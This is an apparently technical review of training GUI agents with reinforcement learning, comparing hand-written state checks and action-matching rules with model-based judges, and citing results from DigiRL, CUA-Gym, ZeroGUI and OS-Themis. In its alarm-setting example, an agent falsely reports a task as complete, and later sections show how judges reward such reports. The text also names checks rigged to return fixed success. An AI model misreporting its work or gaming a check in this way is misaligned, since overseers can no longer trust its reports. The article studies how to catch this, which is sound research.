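# Learned reward models in place of hand-written rules for training GUI agents

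## How a GUI agent is fine-tuned with rewards

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out instructions by operating the windows, menus and buttons of a phone, browser or desktop computer (its graphical user interface, or GUI). It takes in what is on the screen and acts by clicking, tapping, typing and scrolling. This is useful because a lot of software, such as older systems in banks and hospitals, has no programming interface that would let another program send it commands, so it can only be operated through the screen. Earlier automation tools relied on scripts that named page elements or screen positions in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call those scripts brittle and contrast them with agents that can handle an unfamiliar interface.

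Most GUI agents start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers first train it on recorded examples of computer tasks. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself, each attempt or action receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from a rule, meaning fixed, hand-written code, such as a script that opens a saved spreadsheet and checks a cell. It can also come from a learned evaluator, meaning any model that assigns reward, whether developers prompt an off-the-shelf VLM or train one for the job. Several research groups have proposed replacing rules with learned evaluators, mainly because nobody can write rules for everything people do on a computer. Whether this is a good idea depends on how often each kind of reward is wrong, how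 a wrong reward affects an agent in training, how good the resulting agents are, and how much each approach costs.

### What the agent sees and does

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, usually a screenshot and sometimes also the page's underlying text structure, and writes an action. Software executes the action on the device and returns a new observation. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent for Android phones that received the last two screenshots and could tap or slide at given coordinates, type text, or press buttons such as Home, Back and Enter. One of its instructions was to go to an online shop, search for a particular headset and select the first entry. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave its web agent the instruction, the latest screenshot, and a list of every earlier action with the short written reasoning that preceded it. It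 left out earlier screenshots because images take up so much of a model's input.

Researchers call the agent model the policy when they treat it as a function that takes the situation so far and returns the next action. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt at a task. It contains the screenshots, the actions and often the agent's stated reasoning.

Hu and colleagues model the setting as a partially observable decision process because a screenshot shows only part of the device's true state, which includes files, databases, application memory and network conditions. For example, a page may display "saved" before the record has reached the database. An evaluator that reads only screenshots has the same limitation as the agent when it assigns rewards, whereas a script with access to the file system can check more of the state.

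Desktop agents are usually tested on *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks in real applications, each with a script that checks the result. People could complete about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. On OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version from July 2025, the best single model in the NorthCUA Team's *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) scored 88.6% in November 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a score of 90.2% for an agent framework that can also run code.

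### Why imitation gives way to reinforcement learning

The most direct way to train an agent is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, also known as behaviour cloning. Developers collect successful trajectories and train the model to assign a higher probability to the action recorded for each screen.

When the agent makes a mistake, it lands on a screen that the demonstrators never visited, and its training doesn't cover how to get back. Hu and colleagues cite the standard result on how such mistakes compound. If the agent errs with probability ε at each of H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows as Hε, but in the worst case the accumulated loss grows as H²ε, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the first quantity is 0.5 and the second is 25, half the number of steps.

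Interfaces also change after the recording. Bai and colleagues tested the effect of this on live shopping sites. They trained an agent on data from 1 to 3 June 2024, then froze one copy and let another keep learning from new attempts between 7 and 11 June. The frozen copy's performance gradually fell over those days, while continued training prevented the decline.

Filtered behaviour cloning falls between copying demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the tasks itself, an evaluator discards the failures, and the agent then imitates the remaining attempts. He and colleagues object that this method overfits to easy tasks, penalises reasoning worded differently from the retained example, and learns nothing from failure. It still did far better than supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations in Bai and colleagues' Android tasks, with a success rate of 57.8% against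 17.7%. Their reinforcement learning method reached 67.2%, so filtered behaviour cloning achieved about four fifths of reinforcement learning's gain over supervised fine-tuning. Both methods needed a verdict on every attempt, so the question of who or what judges the attempts arises well before the choice of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, adds less in NorthCUA-Pro, a strong 2026 system. The model scored 75.8% on OSWorld-Verified after broad initial training and 85.9% after supervised training on long, checked workflows. Reinforcement learning on roughly 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks then raised the score to 88.6%, removing about a fifth of the remaining failures. On OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks, it raised the share of fully completed tasks from 27.3% to 30.6%. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives the usual reason for this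 stage, which is that an agent working independently reaches states missing from its demonstrations and has to learn from its own successes and failures there.

### Four sources of reward

A reward can apply to a single step or a whole trajectory, and either fixed code or a model can compute it.

| | Fixed code decides | A model decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward for a step** | Action-matching rule: compares the proposed action with a recorded reference action | Step scorer (process reward model): judges whether the proposed action helps |
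| **Reward for a trajectory** | State check: a script inspects files, databases or application state after the attempt | Trajectory judge (outcome reward model): reads the record of the attempt and decides whether it succeeded |

A live verifier is a variant of the last cell. After the agent's attempt, this model operates the device to gather evidence before giving its verdict.

The choice between rows affects how precisely the reward can identify mistakes. A trajectory reward is usually a single 1 or 0 given at the end of an attempt. Hu and colleagues put typical attempts at 50 to 200 steps, and a single 0 does not show which steps were wrong. Many tasks are shorter. NorthCUA-Pro's successful attempts on the web benchmark WebArena-Verified took a median of ten decisions, though the longest took 93. A step reward is far more specific, but it has to come from something other than the outcome.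 An action-matching rule compares the agent's action with a recorded correct action, which somebody must have supplied. The step scorer from He and colleagues needs no such record, but it scores each candidate action before it is executed, so it cannot use the resulting screen as evidence.

Developers combine different ways of checking an agent's work. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that verifies both the whole trajectory and the individual action. The NorthCUA system supplements its scripts with a model-based evaluator where their coverage is incomplete, but in reinforcement learning it takes the reward from executable checks.

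Papers in this area use terms inconsistently, which can mislead readers. In *MagicGUI-RMS*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) classify DigiRL as "rule-driven", although they note that a VLM decides whether the task is complete. Hu and colleagues sort rewards into rules, prompted language-model judges and learned rewards, so they don't count a prompted judge as "learned". They also say an evaluator's judgment can count as a "verifiable" reward, a term many readers would take to mean a check by code. The important distinction for error rates and cost is whether code or a model judges success, and on that basis DigiRL's reward comes from a learned evaluator.

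### From a reward to an update

Current systems mostly turn rewards into training updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

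Suppose the instruction is "set an alarm for 7:30 on weekdays" and the agent makes four attempts.

| Attempt | What happens | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the clock app, adds an alarm for 7:30, picks Monday to Friday and saves | 1 | +1 |
| B | Sets the alarm for every day of the week, then reports that the task is complete | 0 | −1 |
| C | Saves the correct alarm by an unusual route, reaching the clock through the phone's search bar | 1 | +1 |
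| D | Gives up before saving any alarm | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. Training raises the probability of the actions in A and C and lowers it for those in B and D. Filtered behaviour cloning would have copied A and C and ignored the other two.

The objective that He and colleagues give uses two limits on how far training moves the policy. It multiplies each advantage by the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, so there is little to gain from moving the policy far on a single batch. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model.

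In the trajectory version, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. B opened the right app and entered the right time, but those actions get −1 along with the actual mistake. The same correct actions get a positive advantage in successful attempts, so the unfair penalties tend to cancel over many groups, but this takes a lot of attempts. In the step version, the group is several candidate actions for the same screen. On the screen where the user picks the days, "Monday to Friday" and "every day" would be compared directly.

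When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on p, the share of attempts in the group that succeed. Each success gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. He and colleagues consider this a benefit because it automatically concentrates training on situations where the policy often fails. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean, and the policy learns nothing from the group. The NorthCUA Team therefore began by selecting tasks on which trial attempts had mixed outcomes.

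In one alternative to GRPO, Bai and colleagues trained additional models to predict the chance of success, one of them from the current screen. They estimated each action's advantage from a mixture of the final result and the change in that prediction, then had the agent imitate only the actions whose estimated advantage exceeded 1/H, where H is the maximum number of steps. All of these methods take the reward as given, so they use a wrong reward in the same way as a correct one.

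### How to measure an evaluator

An evaluator can go wrong in two directions. It can accept a failed attempt, which is a false success (a false positive), or it can reject an attempt that succeeded. Precision and recall measure the two separately:

- Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded.
- Recall is the share of really successful attempts that the evaluator accepted.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are.

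For a step scorer the definitions are the same, with correct actions in place of successful attempts.

In the alarm example, an evaluator that accepts A, B and C has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. One that accepts only A has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.67. Both judge three of the four attempts correctly, so they have the same accuracy, but the first rewards B's false report and the second penalises C for taking a valid route.

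Accuracy is also misleading when most attempts fail. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' judgments with the hand-written test cases of WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, and the best evaluator agreed with the tests 82.1% of the time. The agent succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so an evaluator that rejected every attempt would have agreed with the tests about 85% of the time. Its recall would have been zero, making it useless for training.

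### A short chronology

An important early paper on learned evaluators for GUI agents, by Pan and colleagues in April 2024, showed that VLMs could grade arbitrary attempts without demonstrations or task-specific code, either with a single verdict on the trajectory or step by step. Depending on the benchmark and the evaluator, the GPT-4V and caption-based versions agreed with test cases or human judges 74.4% to 92.9% of the time. Filtering attempts with such verdicts improved an agent on Apple's iOS, for which no training data existed, by around 75% in relative terms. Two months later, DigiRL used this kind of evaluator for online reinforcement learning on Android. Also in 2024, Qi and colleagues' WebRL took a similar approach to websites, using an outcome reward model and generating new practice tasks from the agent's failures.

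Rule-based rewards became prominent in GUI agent training in 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 showed that rewards which code can check were enough to produce large gains in mathematical reasoning. UI-R1 and GUI-R1, for example, scored single actions against recorded reference answers, so training didn't require running live devices.

In January 2026, Li and colleagues surveyed this work and described a transition from static rules to reward models that improve together with the agent. The dates only partly fit that account. Model-based verdicts were in use before the wave of R1-style rules, and the sequence looks tidier than it was because Li and colleagues classified DigiRL as rule-based. They also used deterministic rules to label part of the data for their own reward model. Later systems have not settled on one direction either. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, from September 2026, calls success-or-failure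 labels from final-state checks insufficient for open-ended tasks. Two months later, NorthCUA-Pro scored its 88.6% after reinforcement learning on rewards from executable checks.

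## The case for deterministic checks

Fixed code gives the same final state the same score every time, so if an agent's measured success rises during training, a change in the scorer can't be the cause. Running code also takes almost no compute compared with calling a large model, which matters because one pass over the training tasks can require scoring thousands of attempts.

The agent's account of its work doesn't affect the score either. In the alarm example, a model that judges the trajectory may accept attempt B's false report of success, whereas a script that looks up the stored alarms never receives the report. In a ride-hailing task described in *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose the wrong intermediate stops. A VLM judge missed the mistake, but code that inspected the program's data detected it.

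Supporters of rules also point to the success of code-checked rewards in mathematics and software engineering. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of checkable tasks has repeatedly limited progress in those fields and now limits it in computer use. Hu and colleagues list changes in web addresses, page structure, form contents and database records as evidence that code can check in graphical interfaces. They rank rules as the most precise source of reward, and say that language-model judges handle a broader range of tasks but may hallucinate.

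### Comparing an action with a recorded one

An action-matching rule takes its reference actions from a recording of a successful attempt, one for each screen. He and colleagues used a rule of this kind as a baseline for their step scorer, following the design that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used in *GUI-Libra*:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × (type × text × position)

Each of the four terms is either 1 or 0.

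- Format is 1 if the output has separate reasoning and answer sections and software can parse the answer into an action.
- Type is 1 if the proposed action is of the same kind as the reference, such as a click or a scroll.
- Text is 1 if the typed words overlap enough with the reference text, meaning that their F1 score is above 0.5.
- Position is 1 if the click falls inside the rectangle around the reference element.

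A term that doesn't apply, such as the text term for a click, counts as 1. The formula multiplies the last three terms, so one mismatch loses the whole 0.9, and a well-formed answer scores either 1 or 0.1.

The word-overlap test allows some variation. Suppose the recorded action is to type "wireless noise cancelling headset". An agent that types "noise cancelling headset" matches three of the four words and adds none, so its F1 is about 0.86 and it passes. An agent that types only "headset" has an F1 of 0.4 and fails, even though an online shop might well find the product from that one word.

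*UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), an early system of this type, used a simpler sum, with one point each for the right action type, a click inside the reference rectangle and the required format. Training only on 136 examples that the base model had got wrong raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 65.0% to 83.3% on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for locating an element from a description. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution professional software, the score rose from 11.8% to 17.8%.

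Supervised fine-tuning of the same model on 2,000 examples reached 75.7% and 15.8% on the two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the same examples, with an additional reward for short answers, reached 89.2% and 33.5%. These are large differences, but both benchmarks test whether a click lands inside the right rectangle, which the reward also measured. Each instruction concerned a single screen, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their design remains limited in dynamic environments.

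A hit-or-miss reward gives a click one pixel outside a button the same score as a click on the far side of the screen. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced it with a reward that falls off smoothly with distance. They took the idea from data on human clicks, which cluster around the centre of an element in roughly a bell curve:

position reward = exp(−½ × [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²])

Here dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the predicted centre and the true one, and σx and σy are half the element's width and height. If a button is 100 pixels wide and the prediction falls 10 pixels beyond its right edge, level with the centre, then dx is 60, σx is 50 and the reward is about 0.49. The same 60-pixel error on an icon 20 pixels wide gets almost no reward, so small targets require more precision. A second term rewards overlap between the predicted region and the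 true one.

The model that Tang and colleagues trained with this smooth reward scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2. With a hit-or-miss reward it scored 87.4%, slightly below the 88.8% they list for the model before this training. When they applied the smooth reward only to predictions inside the correct rectangle, accuracy was 88.4%, so most of the improvement came from partial credit for near misses. The smooth reward is as deterministic as the original rule, and it still requires someone to have marked the correct element.

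Action-matching rules penalise some correct actions, and people who use them accept this. On many screens several actions would advance the task, but the recording contains only one of them, a problem that Yang and colleagues call partial verifiability. Suppose the recorded action on the home screen in the alarm task is a tap on the clock icon. The policy produces four actions: two tap the icon, one opens the phone's search bar, which is also a valid way to reach the clock, and one opens the calendar. Under the formula above they score 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training discourages opening the search bar as much as opening the calendar.

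Yang and colleagues kept the rule but trained more cautiously. They retained the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which many similar systems leave out, and reduced the weight of negative updates, because a low score may only mean that an action differed from the recording. Their full recipe, which also includes a new supervised stage, improved models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by 15.6 and 12.2 percentage points on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android apps. Neither the penalty nor the reduced weight helps with screens that have no reference action. The screens in a failed attempt have no verified actions, so the rule cannot score actions there, as He and colleagues point out.

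### Checking the result

A state check examines the state the agent left behind, regardless of the steps it took. OSWorld and AndroidWorld both score attempts this way, using hand-written verification functions. OSWorld's task files specify a saved machine image to start from, a step limit, and the evaluation functions to run afterwards. Wang and colleagues adopted this format for their own tasks.

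For the alarm task, a state check could work as follows:

1. Restore the phone from a snapshot that already contains one alarm, for 6:00 on Saturdays.
2. Let the agent work until it stops or runs out of steps.
3. Read the clock app's stored list of alarms.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the 6:00 alarm is unchanged and there is exactly one new alarm, which is switched on, rings at 7:30 in the morning, and repeats from Monday to Friday and on no other day. Otherwise give 0.

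Attempts A and C pass, even though C takes an unusual route. B fails because its alarm also rings at weekends, and D fails because there is no new alarm. The check still depends on its author's idea of a correct result. If an agent created five alarms, one for each weekday, the user would wake up on time, but this check would give the attempt 0.

State checks can also give partial credit, though this is easy to get wrong. Cao and colleagues use the example of an order for a beef burger without onions. Their formula gives part of the reward if the cart contains a burger and the rest if it contains no onions. With equal weights, an agent that orders the burger with onions gets 0.5, but so does an agent that does nothing, because an empty cart contains no onions.

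A state check examines only the end of an attempt, so it cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that happens to recreate the same final state, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The bigger practical problem is labour. Wang and colleagues estimate that writing one task by hand, with its instruction, starting state and check, takes an expert hours. Every new application also needs its own setup procedure and way of reading the result. In *GSAR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call hand-written checks precise but impractical to scale when a model generates the tasks.

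### Having coding agents write the checks

Supporters of rules have responded by giving this work to coding agents. The CUA-Gym pipeline from Wang and colleagues produces each task's instruction, starting state and check together. It starts from a list of an application's features, which has 147 entries for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. One resulting task asks the agent to format a column as euros with two decimals.

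Three agents then turn the instruction into a training task. The Generator writes one script that prepares the starting state and another that produces the correct final state, and runs them on two virtual machines. The Discriminator writes the check. It can read the instruction and the state of both machines, but not the Generator's scripts. The Orchestrator manages the machines and decides whether the other two agents need another round.

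Wang and colleagues call the restriction on the Discriminator an information barrier. They added it because an agent that writes both parts tends to write a check that retraces its own construction steps instead of testing whether the task is done. For the euro column, such a check might require the exact format code from the Generator's script and reject an equivalent one.

The Orchestrator accepts a task if it meets five conditions:

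- The script for the starting state runs without errors.
- The script for the final state runs without errors.
- The check gives the correct final state a score of 1.
- The check gives the starting state a score of 0.
- A scan of the check's code finds no forbidden shortcuts, such as returning a fixed success value or giving points merely because a file exists.

The burger formula would fail here because the empty cart at the start would score 0.5. The pipeline rejects any task that does not meet all the conditions within five rounds.

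Accepted tasks then go through two model-based filters. In the first, language models from different families vote on whether the instruction, starting state and check fit together. This removed about 3,100 tasks. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times, and both the check and a VLM judge score the results. The pipeline drops tasks that the model never solves and sends the check back for revision if its average score differs too much from the judge's. This removed another 1,278 tasks. Together the filters removed about 12% of the accepted tasks.

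The reward during training therefore comes from fixed code, but models generated that code, and a learned evaluator helped decide which checks to keep. This weakens the contrast between deterministic and learned rewards. If a check is too loose and the evaluator misses the problem, the task stays in the dataset, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some such checks may remain. The advantage over judging every attempt with a model is that developers can inspect a check, correct it once and reuse it.

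The finished dataset has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 16 of them desktop applications and 94 mock web applications. Real websites are hard to train on because they require logins, limit traffic and cannot be reset to an earlier state. Coding agents therefore built imitations of services for email, team chat, shopping and other purposes. Each imitation has a programming interface that lets a script load a starting state, read the current state and list every changed field. For example, a check for a team-chat task can give a quarter of the reward if a channel's name has changed to "engineering" and the rest for other changes.

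### What agents learned from these checks

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models first with supervised learning on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then with reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, base | OSWorld-Verified, trained | WebArena, base | WebArena, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
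| 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The smaller model scored only about 53% on OSWorld-Verified when reinforcement learning began, so the supervised stage does not explain its improvement. In separate runs with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set produced the highest score, and its curve showed no sign of levelling off. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once each, so the size of the gains is uncertain, but their direction agrees with NorthCUA-Pro's gain from executable checks.

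Leaving the route open let the smaller model find a more efficient way to work. During training, it began to issue several actions in a single turn, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and selecting PDF. Its attempts became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss in performance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the step limit, since attempts that finished in time received higher rewards than those that ran out of steps. An action-matching rule with one recorded action per screen would have treated these combined turns as mismatches.

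The evidence that a wider range of environments helps is less direct. Wang and colleagues found reinforcement learning too expensive for this comparison, so they fine-tuned the smaller model on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mock web applications:

| Environments | Attempts in total | Attempts per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

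Moving from 10 environments to 80 with the same number of attempts improved results modestly, and doubling the attempts across the 80 environments improved them substantially more. The paper concludes that more attempts cannot substitute for more environments, but it does not include the run needed to test this, with 6,000 attempts in 10 environments. The experiment supports the narrower claim that using more environments helps when the number of attempts is fixed.

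### Mock applications, live applications and a direct comparison with a judge

The mock applications in CUA-Gym leave out much of what makes live software difficult. Wang and colleagues list login procedures, connections to other services, network delays, traffic limits and rare server failures as missing. WebArena also uses copies of websites, so the improvements there do not show how the agents would handle these conditions.

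Cao and colleagues tested the move to live software more directly. They worked with mini-apps, small applications that run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. An existing agent first attempted each task in the real mini-app. A coding model then used the screenshots and actions, even from failed attempts, to write a small web application for that one task, with the reward check built in.

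The coding model reviewed its own reward code and wrote a test script that performed the ideal sequence of actions to confirm that the check responded correctly. It had up to five tries, and about 83% of the applications passed. Cao and colleagues kept the last version of each application that failed, so that the set of tasks would match the one for live training.

They trained the same agent in three ways and ran it on 149 tasks in real mini-apps, where human annotators judged the results:

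| Where the agent trained | Source of reward | Real tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | None | 55 (36.9%) |
| Live mini-apps | VLM judge | 61 (40.9%) |
| Synthetic applications | VLM judge | 62 (41.6%) |
| Synthetic applications | Code | 63 (42.3%) |

Training on synthetic applications worked about as well as training on real ones, which partly answers the worry about mock applications. However, the tasks were short, and successful attempts in the synthetic applications averaged fewer than six steps. Each application also only had to reproduce what one task required.

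The last two rows differ only in the reward, so comparing them directly tests whether code gives a better reward than a judge. The difference is one task out of 149, which is far too small to support Cao and colleagues' claim that the result confirms the advantage of code.

CUA-Gym says that noise in VLM judges' rewards destabilises training. It cites an experiment from ZeroGUI, a 2025 system, in which false successes had this effect, not one of its own. In the comparison on synthetic mini-apps, however, training with a judge produced nearly the same agent as training with code checks, even though the judge was lenient. When the judge-trained agent attempted synthetic versions of the 149 tasks, a VLM judge accepted 69.8% of its attempts and the code checks fully accepted 47.7%. An agent can therefore learn from a judge that accepts many failures, at least on short tasks. A single comparison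 of this size doesn't rule out instability in longer training runs.

### Taking the answer from a finished example

A check is easier to write when a correct result already exists. In *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), researchers at Alibaba gave agents a running application and asked them to build a working copy. A test generator operates the original and turns its recorded responses into hidden tests for the copy. Some tests check text and the state of buttons or fields, while others check visual properties such as layout and colour. Every test must pass on the original and go through human review before the researchers finalise the set. An agent's score is the share of tests its copy passes, so incomplete work still earns credit. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of ten models, with 58.1% overall, but passed every programmatic test on only 2.8% of the 250 benchmark tasks.

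The researchers used tests of this kind to select 35,000 high-scoring attempts and fine-tuned two models on them. Both models improved on five other benchmarks, by up to 17.9 percentage points. Because the models only imitated selected attempts, these results don't show what would happen if an agent optimised directly against the tests. The method also relies on a finished application to copy, which most everyday computer tasks lack.

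Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary phone tasks, but used a model to make the comparison. Their GSAR system takes the final screenshot of a successful attempt, numbers the elements on it, and has a VLM select the ones that show the task is complete. For the alarm task, these might be the entry for 7:30, its weekday label and its switch. During training, another VLM uses the marked screenshot as an answer key, along with the new attempt's current screen and action history, to decide whether the task is done. For some difficult tasks that models could not complete, people supplied the final screen by doing the task by hand.

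Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary judges accept so many failures partly because they have no example of the completed state, and similar-looking screens can correspond to different outcomes. In their tests on more than 300 attempts at AndroidWorld tasks, GSAR was over 90% accurate and came closest to the rule-based results. This suggests that some of a rule's advantage comes from having a reference answer, which a model can also use. GSAR still has a judge's main weaknesses. Its verdict can be wrong even with a correct reference answer, and it cannot confirm a change that never appears on the screen.

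## The case for judging whole trajectories with a model

Coding agents make checks less work to write, but a person or model still has to decide in advance what a correct result looks like. Supporters of trajectory judges argue that this is often impossible. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different outcomes can satisfy one instruction and that no rule can list them all. An instruction to draw a picture, for example, has unlimited acceptable results. Even the state check for the alarm task rejects one valid result, five separate weekday alarms.

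Rules also tie the reward to particular software. Each application needs its own code for reading the result, and an update can break that code. Stored answers go out of date even if the software stays the same. Wan and colleagues give the example of a task to find out who runs a company, since the correct answer changes when the company appoints someone else. One of DigiRL's tasks, finding out what is on a burger chain's menu, has the same problem.

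A model that reads the record of an attempt avoids these difficulties because it compares the instruction with what happened on the screen. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds that a judge only has to assess the states an agent reaches, whereas the author of a script has to anticipate every case. A judge can also score old recordings. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a script can't do this because there is no longer a live machine to inspect.

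Mock applications avoid some of these problems by freezing the software and its content. They don't help with live websites or open-ended instructions, where the argument for a model judge is strongest. That argument assumes the model reads the record correctly.

### Why attempt B is hard to judge

A judge with the full record would probably score the four alarm attempts like this:

| Attempt | Evidence in the record | Likely score |
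|---|---|---|
| A | The saved alarm shows 7:30, Monday to Friday | 1 |
| B | Right app, right time, a saved alarm and a report of success, but the alarm repeats every day | 0 if the judge notices the days, otherwise 1 |
| C | The same saved alarm as in A, after a search for the clock app | 1 |
| D | No screen shows a new alarm | 0 |

C is easy to assess because the judge has no recorded route to compare it with. B is much harder because nearly everything in its record suggests the task was completed. The only contrary evidence is a small label next to the alarm.

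Judges also rely heavily on the agent's text. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning and action descriptions from the input, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts. The text is useful evidence in most attempts, but in B it is wrong on the one point that matters. The most common mistake of every judge in the study was accepting an incomplete task.

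### DigiRL, WebRL and ZeroGUI

Bai and colleagues built DigiRL's judge by extending Pan and colleagues' evaluator. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with a few example attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures, and used the same judge for every task. The judge needed no other labels and disagreed with human judgment 2.8% of the time on average. It decided whether the current screen showed a completed task. This works if the goal is to open a product page, but the current screen may not show whether an agent deleted one photo or two.

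WebRL used a trained outcome model instead of a prompted one. It generates its own practice tasks, which *WEBSERV* (2025) describes as a self-evolving curriculum. Nobody has written checks for these tasks, so WebRL needs an evaluator that can handle unfamiliar instructions. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups WebRL's evaluator with those that learn from human feedback or expert trajectories, and argues that such data is expensive and that the resulting models cope poorly with new environments.

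ZeroGUI did without a trained judge, partly because many interactive environments had no set of tasks to train one on. GPT-4o proposed tasks from a screenshot of the starting state and some example instructions. Some of the tasks were impossible on purpose, so that the agent would learn to report failure. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open VLM, then judged the attempts without any training labels. Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of attempts by hand only to compare different ways of running the judge:

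| Input to the judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | 47.5% | 40.4% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% |

Adding the agent's responses raised recall, but these figures imply that it also increased the number of accepted failures by about three quarters. ZeroGUI therefore leaves the responses out. It also queries the model four times and gives a reward of 1 only if the model accepts the trajectory every time. Voting removed about 40% of the accepted failures, but also 17% of the accepted successes. The model had accepted the remaining failures all four times, so voting does little about mistakes that the model makes consistently.

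### Checking milestones

Reading a long attempt in a single pass also risks what Li and colleagues call evidence dilution, where dozens of correct but unimportant steps outweigh the one failure that decides the outcome. Their system, OS-Themis, divides the work among four roles, all filled by off-the-shelf VLMs, so it needs no training labels.

- The Selector picks the steps that the task depends on, called milestones, and describes what each should have achieved.
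- The Verifier checks each milestone using the screenshots before and after that step, along with the action and the agent's text.
- The Reviewer looks for missing milestones, lenient criteria and weak evidence, and sends any problems back for another round.
- The Judge reads the whole exchange and gives a verdict of 1 or 0.

For attempt B, the Selector might list opening the clock app, entering 7:30 and saving the alarm as milestones. The Reviewer should then flag that no milestone covers the choice of days, and the added check would reveal the mistake.

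The Judge can't require every milestone to pass. When Li and colleagues tried this, recall fell to 5.0%, because agents often complete a task despite an imperfect step. They also chose a deliberately critical Reviewer, which raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3% compared with having no Reviewer. They accepted the lower recall because a false success reinforces incorrect behaviour.

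To test the reward in training, they had two Qwen3-VL agents practise on 96 generated phone tasks with different judges. SEAgent, one of the alternatives, is an open model trained as a critic. The agents then achieved these success rates on AndroidWorld:

| Source of reward | 4-billion-parameter agent | 8-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 47.8% | 50.0% |
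| ZeroGUI, 235-billion-parameter judge | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8-billion-parameter judge | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235-billion-parameter judge | 51.3% | 54.7% |

OS-Themis gave the best results for both agents, even with the small judge, so dividing up the work appears to have mattered more than model size. The comparison with ZeroGUI is less fair than it looks because Li and colleagues gave it only the last two screenshots, although its original design uses all of them.

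In a larger run with 1,024 tasks, the smaller agent reached 55.6%. Li and colleagues also used OS-Themis for filtered behaviour cloning. They collected 15,110 attempts and fine-tuned the agents on those that OS-Themis accepted, which improved the smaller agent by 6.9 percentage points and the larger one by 5.0. Fine-tuning on all the attempts made both agents worse.

### Judging from the screen alone

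ZeroGUI hides the agent's responses from the judge. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge, ExeVRM, whose only inputs are the instruction and a video with one frame per step. B's report of success therefore can't mislead it, and it works with any agent, however that agent formats its actions and reasoning.

High-resolution video takes a lot of compute to process, and much of a typical screen stays the same from one step to the next. ExeVRM therefore discards many image patches before they reach the language model. It drops patches in large uniform areas, such as an empty background, and patches that nearly match the last version it kept of that part of the screen. When an agent changes the days of an alarm, ExeVRM should keep the new day labels and drop the unchanged parts of the page.

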